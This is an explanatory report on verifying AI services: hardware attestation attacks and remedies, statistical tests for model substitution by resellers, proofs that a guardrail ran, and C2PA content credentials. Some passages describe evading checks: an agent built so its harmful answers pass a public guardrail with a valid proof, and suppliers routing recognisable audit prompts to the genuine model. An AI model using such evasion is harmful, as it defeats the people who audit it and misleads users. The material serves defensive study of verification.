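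The team also forged an Intel quote with nonsensical measurements, and it verified as UpToDate. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, uses this example to argue that attestation can no longer replace physical security. A customer who compared the measurements with reference values would have rejected this quote, but a serious forger would copy the right values from the supplier's website and pass the check.

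Each Intel processor has its own key, so stealing one key compromises only one machine's identity. But a verifier who accepts any genuine Intel processor will accept quotes signed with that key, no matter where the service is running. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, calls this a "Break Once, Run Everywhere" attack.

Intel can revoke a stolen key if it finds out about the theft, but it has no reason to revoke one if the attacker keeps the theft secret. The researchers had set up a bot that issued fake quotes signed with a genuine key. Intel revoked that key and told verifiers to download its revocation list again after 9 November. The checking tool that came with the bot still accepted the fakes because it used an old copy of the list.

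Better protection for the attestation keys alone wouldn't solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain that runs private programs and whose computers all share one master key. The researchers obtained the key by reading another secret directly from a protected program, without forging a quote.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

The two other attacks, published a few weeks before TEE.fail, work on the older DDR4 memory.

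| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Cost of the device | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the device does | Redirects reads and writes | Records traffic | Records traffic |
| Technologies affected | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP (AMD's confidential virtual machines) | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Main result | Access to protected memory, which the attacker can corrupt or replay | An Intel attestation key within 45 minutes | An Intel attestation key and forged quotes |

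WireTap also came from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and TEE.fail extends it to newer machines. The WireTap team used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret's network, which sent them a secret that only protected machines should receive. They recommended that such networks stop admitting arbitrary computers based on an attestation.

Battering RAM's device behaves like ordinary wiring until the attacker switches it on. According to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, this lets it get past the fixes Intel and AMD made after BadRAM, a 2024 attack from the same team. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers confirmed no software or firmware update can repair the flaw. They also published everything needed to build the device, so a customer should assume that a determined operator can get one.

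### The case for excluding physical attacks

None of this changed the manufacturers' position. Intel's announcement on the day of publication, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that such attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, according to Wombatech (2025).

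The manufacturers reasonably argue that an attacker needs the machine itself, and that large cloud companies guard theirs well. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* lists Google's armed guards, biometric locks and round-the-clock surveillance. Even an insider would have to bring in the device, install it on a working server and retrieve the data without a colleague noticing. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, add that a cloud company caught doing this to its customers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

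Guarding the servers works well against burglars and fairly well against a single dishonest employee. It doesn't help a customer who doubts the operator itself, because the guards work for the operator. An AI supplier that keeps its servers in its own building can give a technician hours of physical access to one of them.

Guards at a cloud company's data centre don't make a quote trustworthy either. Suppose a supplier says it rents protected servers from a well-known cloud. It could buy one processor of the same type, extract the key in its own office and use it to sign quotes for an unprotected server. The cloud company's security wouldn't help, because the supplier wouldn't be using its machines. The customer couldn't tell, because an ordinary quote doesn't show where the processor is.

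How much this weakens a quote depends on what share of the suppliers that falsely claim protection would forge one. If one in 20 would, a pass has an evidential weight of 20, but if half would, the weight is only 2. Nobody has measured the real share, but it must have risen when the cost of the equipment fell from $170,000 to $1,000.

A government could also secretly order an operator to cooperate. An operator under such an order has the same access as a dishonest one, and reputation is less of a deterrent if nobody is allowed to reveal what happened. The Ritual engineer's example is the national security letter, a US demand for records that usually forbids the recipient to mention it. It is a poor example because these letters cover records such as subscriber details, not the contents of a server's memory.

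### Genuine quotes from the wrong machine

An operator can use a relay attack to mislead a customer without stealing a key. It passes the customer's request for evidence to an honest machine and returns that machine's quote. The signature and measurements are genuine, but they come from a different computer than the one that will handle the customer's data.

*Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains the usual defence, which is to tie the quote to the connection's key. Meta's system does this, but some systems put only the random challenge in the quote. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes an attack on weak connection designs in which the attacker sets up one session with the protected machine and another with the customer, reuses the evidence from the first in the second, and reads the traffic in both. Against stronger designs, the attacker needs a private key from inside the TEE, which physical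 attacks like these can now extract.

Another check tests whether two pieces of protected software are on the same machine. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), the program that produces the quote encrypts a random number with a key derived from its processor, and the program serving the customer tries to decrypt it with a key derived the same way. If the programs are on different machines, the keys differ and the decryption fails. This catches quotes forwarded from another machine, but it presumably wouldn't stop someone who can read those keys from memory.

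### Proof of Cloud

If the hardware can't keep its owner out, the customer needs to know who the owner is. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use "Proof of Cloud" for any cryptographic evidence that a protected machine is in a known company's data centre. Cloud customers already trust that company, usually implicitly, not to attach devices to its servers, and Proof of Cloud identifies the company.

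One version, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), adds evidence from the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Rezabek works with the blockchain company Flashbots, which helped develop the method. On a server that a customer rents whole, Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes it roughly as follows:

1. The server measures its firmware and operating system as it starts and records the results in its TPM.
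2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only if those measurements match an approved configuration. A certificate from the cloud company links the TPM to its data centre.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts the digest of the TPM's public key in its own quote.
4. The verifier sends a new challenge, receives a quote from the processor and another from the TPM, and checks that the key, the challenge and the measurements they have in common all agree.

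An attacker might run the virtual machine at home and have a rented server handle the TPM's part. The home machine's quote would then contain the digest of a different TPM key, so the check would fail. The method also shows which host software started the server, so it can expose an altered hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines.

The protection is weaker on an ordinary cloud virtual machine, where the TPM is a program that the cloud company runs, so the link between the two quotes depends on the company's honesty. DCEA also needs cloud companies to give customers access to TPM evidence, which some may be reluctant to do. TPMs are also slow, and Sakurai cites about half a second for a quote from a physical one. The prototype runs on Google Cloud with Intel TDX, and AMD's technology currently lacks some of the registers DCEA needs.

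Rezabek and colleagues prove that DCEA resists relay attacks, but the proof assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures. TEE.fail undermines that assumption for Intel machines in an attacker's hands. A verifier should therefore also check that the cloud company owns the processor that signed the quote, as Intel's proposal does.

### Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel's *Platform Ownership Endorsement* (POE) is a signed statement that a machine belongs to a particular owner. Each server generates an identifier when it first starts and includes it in its quotes. The owner, or someone acting for it, signs an endorsement linking that identifier to the owner's name. The verifier checks the quote as usual, then looks for a valid endorsement with the same identifier.

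Requiring a cloud company's endorsement of the machine should stop a forger who has stolen a key from a processor at home. Intel's certificate for the key contains the identifier of the machine the key came from, and no cloud company will have endorsed that machine. Sakurai makes this argument for a similar scheme, TEE Anchor, which works with Intel, AMD and Arm technology and lets any organisation endorse its own machines. TEE Anchor added about 5 milliseconds to each check on Intel hardware. AMD has a comparable feature, a signing key that it issues for a named cloud company's machines, but this seems to be available only to cloud companies.

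Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, set out the draft format. Several of their rules matter to anyone relying on an endorsement:

- **Customers choose which signers to trust.** The draft doesn't provide a list, and an endorsement is only as reliable as its signer.
- **The signer may not be the owner.** A customer who wants them to be the same has to check.
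- **The owner's name doesn't affect the technical result.** An endorsement naming an unknown company passes in the same way as one naming Microsoft, so somebody has to look at the name.
- **Endorsements can outlive the facts.** Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default, and the format has no way to cancel one early.

The last rule leaves a gap: if someone takes an endorsed server out of its data centre without resetting it, the server keeps its identifier and continues to pass. A factory reset creates a new identifier, which makes the old endorsement useless, but a thief or a colluding employee would have no reason to do one. Endorsements that expire sooner would reduce how long such a server can pass. TEE Anchor lets the organisation publish its own list of cancelled certificates, which seems a better solution as long as verifiers download it.

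POE also provides no evidence about the host's software. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach think that POE is probably sufficient for conventional cloud services, where contracts bind the companies involved, and that DCEA is more relevant where the companies distrust one another.

Adoption is at an early stage. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool for extracting the identifiers, and the July 2026 draft lists tools for creating and checking endorsements. When the Ritual engineer compared the large cloud companies earlier in the year, Microsoft's Azure already signed evidence that a machine was in its cloud. Google did not yet do this for its confidential virtual machines, though it was reportedly working on it. Google does sign the expected measurements of its firmware, as its *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows,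 but the engineer points out that anyone can download that firmware and run it in a basement.

### Who else the customer has to trust

Each remedy asks the customer to trust somebody besides the chip's manufacturer.

| Evidence | Who else the customer trusts | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary quote | Whoever has the machine, usually without knowing who that is | A forged quote from any operator with a stolen key |
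| DCEA | The cloud company, to guard its servers and certify only its own TPMs | Tampering by the cloud company |
| POE or TEE Anchor | The endorsement's signer, and the owner's guards and inventory records | Tampering by the owner; a server that left the building without a reset |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | The members who inspect machines and vote on the registry, and whoever guards the machines afterwards | Tampering that begins after the inspection |

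The alliance in the last row is a group of organisations that keeps a shared list of processors and their locations. Its name is confusing because it runs only one of the schemes that people call Proof of Cloud. Members visit a data centre and confirm that a given machine is there, so the scheme can work even if the cloud company won't sign anything. But it is slow. zkVerify (2025), a member with an interest in promoting the scheme, said in December 2025 that a sixth machine would be registered in the coming weeks. The alliance also plans automatic, continuous checks, but the Ritual engineer found only the human inspections in operation.

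All these schemes work best when the company endorsing the hardware is not the one being checked. If an AI supplier rents servers from Microsoft and Microsoft endorses them, the supplier can't reach the hardware, and Microsoft has little reason to help it cheat. If the supplier owns the servers and signs its own endorsement, this is still self-attestation, because the customer learns only that the machines belong to the company they were worried about. The same is true when a cloud company runs AI models on its own machines.

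Apple and Meta are partly in this position. Meta's list of authorised processors and Apple's inspections before it issues a server's certificate make it harder for an outsider to pass off a machine at home as one of theirs, but do much less to stop the company itself. The outside observer at Apple's inspections helps, but Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that Apple's approach doesn't let third parties verify the hardware independently.

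Using several operators can make cheating easier to detect, but it exposes confidential data to more parties. If three suppliers run the same calculation and one of them cheats, comparing the results may reveal it. But if a customer sends a confidential document to all three, any of them could attach a device and read it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* makes this point about blockchain networks, where the usual instinct is to add more participants.

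### Flaws that need only software

Knowing which data centre a server is in doesn't protect a customer from attacks over the network or from the host's own software. One such attack, BadAML, uses the host's hardware tables. Trail of Bits had warned Meta about these tables, which can contain small programs that the virtual machine's operating system runs with access to its private memory. The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on AMD hardware. Intel TDX can include the tables in its measurements, but that only helps if the verifier has reference values for them, and the Ritual engineer found that Google published none.

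The verifier's software can also have flaws. A widely available library for checking Intel quotes, dcap-qvl, failed to verify a signature on the data that identifies Intel's genuine quote-signing program. An attacker could therefore invent a signer and produce quotes that the library accepted, without touching a server. Mondoo, a security company, lists every deployment that used the library to check quotes as affected and says the only remedy was to install the corrected version. This flaw was worse than TEE.fail in that it cost nothing to exploit, but an update fixed it completely.

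In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a milder problem in its own library and released an update. The library could return too little detail for customers to judge a machine's security. A supplier that checks quotes on a customer's behalf should be able to say which library it uses and when it last updated that library.

Only new processors can remove the weakness behind TEE.fail. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust fix in hardware. Sakurai had to test TEE Anchor on an emulator because no production chips with Arm's competing technology were available yet. The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research effort, wants to build open chips that regenerate a signing key when needed from tiny physical variations in the silicon, instead of storing it. An attacker's probes would tend to destroy those variations. The initiative's programme for the signing component alone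 will take four years, and the complete processor still needs a feasibility study.

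## Checking which model answered a request

Most customers of AI services receive only an answer and the name of a model. Without an attestation quote from the supplier's hardware, they have to judge from the answer whether the named model produced it.

### Asking the model

The easiest check is to ask the model who made it. *Just Ask* (2026) tried this on 41 models available only through an online service, and 11 of them (26.8%) named the wrong developer. Five claimed to come from OpenAI, four from DeepSeek and four from Anthropic, with some naming different companies when prompted differently. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial conversations, models that got their maker wrong mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Both studies pressured the models, so a plain question would probably produce fewer errors.

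A model has no built-in record of its own name. It learns which name to give from its training text, which mentions popular AI services far more often than obscure ones. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes models that recommend another company's documentation for this reason, as well as models that name the wrong creator. Developers also train new models on answers written by older ones. If some of those answers begin by introducing OpenAI's assistant, the new model can learn the introduction too. *Just Ask* suggests that text from the best-known laboratories explains its results, though it infers this from the names and didn't test it.

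The operator can also tell the model what to answer. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba a system prompt stating that they were Meta's LLaMA. The models then identified themselves correctly much less often, although a few contradicted the instruction.

Even without such an instruction, the answers were too vague to be of much use. Cai and colleagues asked each model about its identity 500 times. The models named their family and developer, but gave their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. If a supplier replaced a large Llama model with a small one, the small one's honest answers would therefore usually not reveal the swap. A wrong name isn't strong evidence of cheating either, since models sometimes give one even when the supplier is running the model it advertised.

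### The supplier's label

A response usually includes a field that names the model. The supplier's software fills in that field, so it is another form of self-attestation. The field is least reliable when the customer gets access through a reseller instead of directly from the developer.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. The study found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of these services.

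Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models from each of three popular resellers. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with a database of known models to find the closest match. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. One reseller charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but the answers it returned most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. In a trial on six endpoints whose models the team knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time.

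The 11 mismatches are good evidence that something was wrong, but weaker evidence of which model actually answered. The models that two resellers sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. A model as small as GLM-4-9B could hardly do that. LLMmap can only choose from its database, so the true model may have been missing. In two other cases, the match was a larger relative of the advertised model, which a supplier trying to save money would have no reason to use.

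A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the same quality. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the LLMmap test through all three resellers, but it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers used the right model but reduced how much it could reason before answering.

Other audits have reached similar conclusions. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested 10 commercial gateways, services that offer several companies' models through one account. They trained classifiers to recognise each model by features such as answer accuracy and the length of its reasoning steps. To check whether gateways silently dropped part of a conversation, they also held 25-turn conversations in which the user stated a preference, changed it midway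 and asked about it at the end. They found undisclosed model substitutions, lost context and charges that differed from the published prices.

There are few replies from suppliers. Zhang and colleagues didn't contact the resellers, in case that changed their behaviour. The closest thing to a reply is in *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), a report on the resale trade by the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊. A reseller called Tang Ke admitted that the business was "not too clean", and said his next platform would have official authorisation, cost more and sell unadulterated models. China's Ministry of State Security had warned on 8 June that some resellers passed off weaker models as premium ones.

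Paying more may not help. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out.

### Comparing answers with a reference copy

If the weights are public, a customer can run a genuine copy and compare its answers with the supplier's. The comparison has to be statistical, because a model's output is partly random and individual answers will differ even if the supplier is honest.

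The audit of 31 Llama endpoints mentioned at the start used a test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. It counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and then calculates

M = R + S − 2B

where R is the average count for pairs of answers from the reference copy, S is the average for pairs from the service, and B is the average for pairs with one answer from each. If both sides use the same model, all three averages should be about equal and M should be close to zero.

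Suppose each side answers a prompt twice, and each word is one token:

- **Reference:** "the red car" and "the red bus"
- **Service:** "a blue car" and "a blue van"

The two reference answers share two words, so R = 2. The service's two answers also share two words, so S = 2. Only one of the four mixed pairs shares a word, the pair in which both answers end in "car", so B = 0.25 and M = 3.5.

To find out whether 3.5 is surprisingly large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sides and recalculate. Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways, which give M = 3.5, −1 and −2.5. The real grouping gives the highest value, but would do so by chance one time in three. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm can't reject the supplier's claim on this evidence and needs more answers.

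Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of 10 answers to each. At a 5% false-alarm rate, their test had a median power (detection rate) of 77.4% against quantized or watermarked copies. At those rates, an honest service would pass 95% of the time and an altered one 22.6% of the time, so an honest service is about four times as likely to pass.

Swaps to another family of models were easier to catch. Gao and colleagues detected all of them in a harder version of the test that compared characters instead of tokens. The test's power fell to 75% when the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 replaced the 70-billion-parameter version, a swap that would save a supplier money.

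In the 2024 audit, Perplexity's endpoints failed for all four Llama models and Amazon's for three. Groq had two failures, and Fireworks and Replicate had one each. None of the companies saw the results before publication, so the paper contains no replies from them. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The code is public, so others can repeat the test for less than a dollar per audit.

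### Honest differences and occasional swaps

A supplier can make substitution harder to detect by using a different model for only some answers. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from a quantized copy, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. In that case a pass has a weight of about 1, because it is about as likely with the substitution as without it.

Honest suppliers choose different settings, such as the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. These settings also change the answers, so a test strict enough to catch occasional swaps may flag many honest suppliers.

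Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address both problems by looking for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. They run each answer through a genuine copy and measure its surprise, which is higher when the copy gives the chosen words a low probability. They then calculate

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / typical variation

If the copy's expected surprise is 40 with a typical variation of 5, an answer with a surprise of 58 has a z of 3.6. An honest supplier's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first finds the temperature that brings their average closest to zero. A few answers from another model will still stand out. The method counts the answers with a z above 3 and compares the total with what honest settings can produce. For Qwen3.8-27B under ordinary use, up to five such answers in 200 were acceptable.

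The method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on any of 26 honest endpoints. Mei and colleagues then replaced 10% of the answers from two advertised models with answers from various substitutes. With 200 requests, the method caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. They also adjusted two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, to tolerate the same range of honest settings, and neither caught any 10% swaps.

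The new method still misses some substitutes. The hardest to detect was the advertised model's previous release, and one deployment of it went undetected at least 93% of the time under ordinary use, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. Endpoints with 4-bit weights mostly passed when the answers were short. In 79% to 99% of audits, the method also flagged a supplier that openly added its own system prompt, so a flag doesn't necessarily mean that the wrong model answered.

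*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. Its test flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time, but it also flagged a change in reasoning effort 61% of the time. Customers may want to know about reduced effort too, but a flag alone isn't enough to accuse the supplier of swapping models.

None of these tests can be trusted if the supplier recognises them. Cai and colleagues point out that a supplier could pass an audit by sending familiar test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Gao and colleagues' test involves asking the same question ten times, which also looks unlike normal use. Mei and colleagues' method needs only one answer to each prompt, so customers can use their own everyday requests, which are much harder to single out.

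### Recomputing a sample of answers

If the supplier cooperates, a verifier can check some of its answers after delivery. The supplier doesn't know in advance which answers the verifier will choose, so it can't use the genuine model only for those. If 5% of answers come from another model and the check always detects them, a random sample of 60 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one.

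Rounding differences interfere with the obvious check, which is to repeat the calculation and look for identical text, just as they do in training. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with random sampling turned off, and no service's answers exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, allow for these small differences. The supplier and the verifier agree on a seed, which determines all the random numbers in advance. For each possible next token *i*, the software calculates

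zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number from the seed. It then picks the token with the highest total. The verifier feeds the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and measures how far each of the supplier's tokens falls short of the highest total.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 2.4 for "blue", 2.3 for "red" and −1.0 for "green". If the supplier's answer has "blue", the gap is zero. If it has "red", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it has "green", the gap is 3.4, which is suspicious.

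More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the supplier was honest. On models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, the method separated 4-bit copies from genuine ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at lower precision, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When honest suppliers used different GPUs, the method sometimes missed the smallest changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

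Checking adds almost no work for the supplier. The verifier needs the weights and suitable hardware, but can process a finished answer three to five times faster than the supplier generated it. Checking one answer in a hundred should therefore take no more than about 1% of the computing the service uses. For a closed model, only the developer or an auditor it trusts can run the check, so customers must rely on one of them.

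Exact matching becomes possible if both sides control the calculation more tightly. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on two NVIDIA H100 machines, all with identical results. The older A100 gave slightly different numbers, so the verifier needs the same type of chip as the supplier.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a supplier show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. The supplier first publishes a *commitment* to its weights, which works much like a digest. With each answer, it sends a proof that weights matching the commitment produced that answer. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights, having a trusted copy of the model or trusting a chip maker.

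The difficulty is that the supplier has to do a lot of work to turn billions of operations into statements it can prove. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the task by proving each layer of the model separately, so that many machines can work at once. The table compares two other systems with re-computation. The times come from different tests, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Parameters | Extra work for the supplier |
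|---|---|---|
| Re-computation with a shared seed | 8 to 30 billion | Almost none |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds per proof |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds per proof, after 986 seconds to commit to the weights |
| zkLLMPoT | 0.125 billion | 16 seconds for 512 tokens |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

The first zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the second from Karvonen and colleagues. They cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from the larger model would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, and covering many tokens with one proof should take much less time. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), built mainly to prove claims about training, covers 512 tokens with each proof.

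Two minutes might be acceptable for an occasional audit, but not for every message in a chat. Llama 3.1 405B also has about 31 times as many parameters as the largest model in the zero-knowledge tests. By comparison, Cai and colleagues found that running a small Llama model inside a TEE reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%.

Checking a proof is much quicker than making one. The proof for the 7-billion-parameter model took 2.36 seconds to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol that takes less computation. It checks the values along a path through the network instead of proving every operation, so it is closer to a spot check than to a full proof. The supplier can commit to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, and the customer can check a proof in about 12 milliseconds.

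Each of these proofs ties an answer to a commitment. Customers can confirm for themselves that the commitment belongs to the advertised model only if the weights are public, as with a digest of the weights in an attestation quote.

### Proving that a safety filter ran

Customers may also want to know whether an answer was checked before they received it. Many companies say that a *guardrail*, a program that looks for harmful or false content, checks everything their AI agents write. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove this without revealing how the agent works.

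The developer puts a public guardrail inside a TEE, together with a program that passes all the agent's messages through the guardrail. The hardware measures both and then loads the private agent. For each response, the TEE signs a statement covering the measurement, the request and the response. The user checks this statement like any other quote.

Jin and colleagues tested this on Amazon's cloud with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The check correctly failed every time they altered the guardrail, the signed statement or the response. Running in the TEE made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and the signature added about a tenth of a second. The server cost about 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent.

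They warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety, partly because guardrails make mistakes. Llama Guard 3, one of the two they tried, recognised only 54% of unsafe messages in their test and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. It therefore passed 89% of safe messages and 46% of unsafe ones, so even a genuine pass has a weight of only about 1.9 for the claim that a message is safe.

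A malicious developer could lower that further. The guardrail is public, so the developer can study it and design an agent whose harmful answers get past it. Jin and colleagues' example is a financial news agent that gives false advice with a valid proof. The measurement also doesn't cover the agent, which could bypass the guardrail if the surrounding program has a flaw. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the agent to text instructions that can't run as code, and asking for guardrails that the wider research community has tested.

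In the experiment, the protected program sent each message to a copy of Llama Guard outside the TEE, offered through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model suppliers. The signed statement shows that the program was written to request Llama Guard's verdict, but users still have to trust OpenRouter and its supplier about which model produced it.

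## Checking where a piece of content came from

A customer who doubts which model is answering can send more requests and test the replies, but someone who receives a photograph, recording or article second-hand usually has only the file. They can check it for a signed record of how it was made, or for a watermark, a hidden pattern that an AI generator adds to its output.

### What a Content Credential contains

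The best-known standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members. It calls the record a *Content Credential*. C2PA (2025) describes three parts:

- *Assertions* are statements about the content, such as which device made it.
- The *claim* lists the assertions and connects them to the signer.
- The *signature* covers the whole record.

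Every record must have an assertion listing actions, such as "created" or "edited", and another called the *hard binding*, which contains a digest of the content. When a camera saves a photo, it writes these assertions, signs the claim with a key stored in the camera, and embeds the record in the file. Editing software can then add its own record, which refers to the original photo as an "ingredient". The prompt someone gave an AI generator can also be an ingredient. Text formats often have no place for a record, so the maker has to store it separately, and anyone who copies only the words doesn't copy the record.

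### Reading a credential

Suppose a newspaper receives a photo of a flood with a credential from a camera. An editor can check it in four steps:

1. **Is the binding intact?** The checking tool compares the picture's digest with the one in the record, which exposes any edit since the camera signed it.
2. **Is the signature valid?** If so, the record is unchanged but, as with signed model weights, the signer could be anyone.
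3. **Is the signer on the trust list?** C2PA publishes a list of certificate authorities, and the tool tests whether one of them vouches for the signer's key. It should also check whether the certificate has expired or the authority has revoked it.
4. **What do the assertions claim, and who observed it?** The editor has to judge this.

Documentation on docs.rs for a C2PA software library lists the possible results as "Invalid", "Valid" and "Trusted". A "Valid" record has passed the first two steps and a "Trusted" record has also passed the third, so an impostor's record can be "Valid".

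C2PA says openly that credentials don't establish whether the provenance information is true. The specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, also distinguishes assertions that the signer made from those it only gathered while writing the record. The camera in the example might supply these:

| Assertion | How the camera knows | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| This camera took the picture | Its software received the picture from the sensor | The picture reached the software another way |
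| The date and time | Its internal clock | Someone set the clock wrongly |
| The photographer's name | Someone entered it | Somebody else was using the camera |

An outside time-stamping service can sign the photo's digest, which shows that the photo existed by the time of signing but not when it was taken. Even if every assertion is true, the photo might show a flood in a different town from the one named in the caption.

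### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera add Content Credentials. Nikon promised this would enable users "to prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera".

Just over a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a photographer, Adam Horshack, had found a way around it. The camera's multiple-exposure mode blends several pictures into one. It accepted a picture without credentials from another camera, and the Z6III signed the result as its own photo. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon had said that the camera wouldn't add provenance to images edited in-camera, but the camera evidently didn't apply that rule to multiple exposures.

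The picture passed the first three steps. The digest matched, the signature came from a genuine Nikon camera, and a public checking website recognised the signer. Only the assertion that this camera had taken the picture was false. C2PA's *FAQs* claim that faking credentials "would require breaking current cryptographic standards", which is wrong, since Horshack faked them without breaking any. Against someone who knew about the flaw, a pass had an evidential weight of about 1, meaning that a fake was about as likely to pass as a genuine picture.

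Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month, it told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had loaded onto cameras, and that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer counted as proof. Photographers who had used the feature honestly lost their evidence too. This was harsh but reasonable, because a checking tool couldn't distinguish their pictures from forgeries.

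Revocation worked only partly. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a camera that didn't reconnect to Nikon's online service could keep signing pictures. Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the manual, confirms that such a camera still displays a revoked certificate as valid. The available checking tools also ignored revocation by default, so Horshack's pictures still passed. They failed when he turned on the revocation check, and he asked the developers of one tool to make it the default.

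The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that time-stamps let a tool accept a signature made before the certificate was revoked. That makes sense if a thief stole the key on a known date. But the Z6III's credentials had the flaw from the day Nikon introduced them, so an early time-stamp on one of its pictures is no reason to trust it.

### What the conformance programme changed

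C2PA had already begun to address weak products through a conformance programme, which the World Privacy Forum says opened in June 2025, two months before Nikon's update. Before that, checking tools relied on an interim list of signers, which C2PA describes as unofficial. Under the programme, the maker of a camera or app signs a legal agreement and documents how the product protects its keys and prevents misuse. If C2PA accepts the product, the maker can get certificates from an authority on the new official list.

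C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Pictures signed under it can still pass, but tools are supposed to show that the pictures met an older standard.

Certificates now also state an assurance level, 1 or 2. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate seller SSL.com, says Level 2 requires stricter controls, including hardware-backed ones. But Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that companies in the first phase had to attest to their own compliance, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. An editor who relied on a certificate from that phase was therefore partly trusting the manufacturer's word about its own product.

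A good reviewer might have caught Nikon's mistake by asking what besides the sensor could supply a picture for signing. Protecting the signing key better wouldn't have helped, since nobody had to steal it.

Level 2 has also had a failure. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image that passes as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel Camera, a Level 2 app. He argues that anyone who gains full control of an Android phone can get such an app to sign arbitrary files, and that Google can't realistically fix this on existing phones. The problem is similar to that of servers controlled by their operators, because the phone belongs to the person who may want to cheat.

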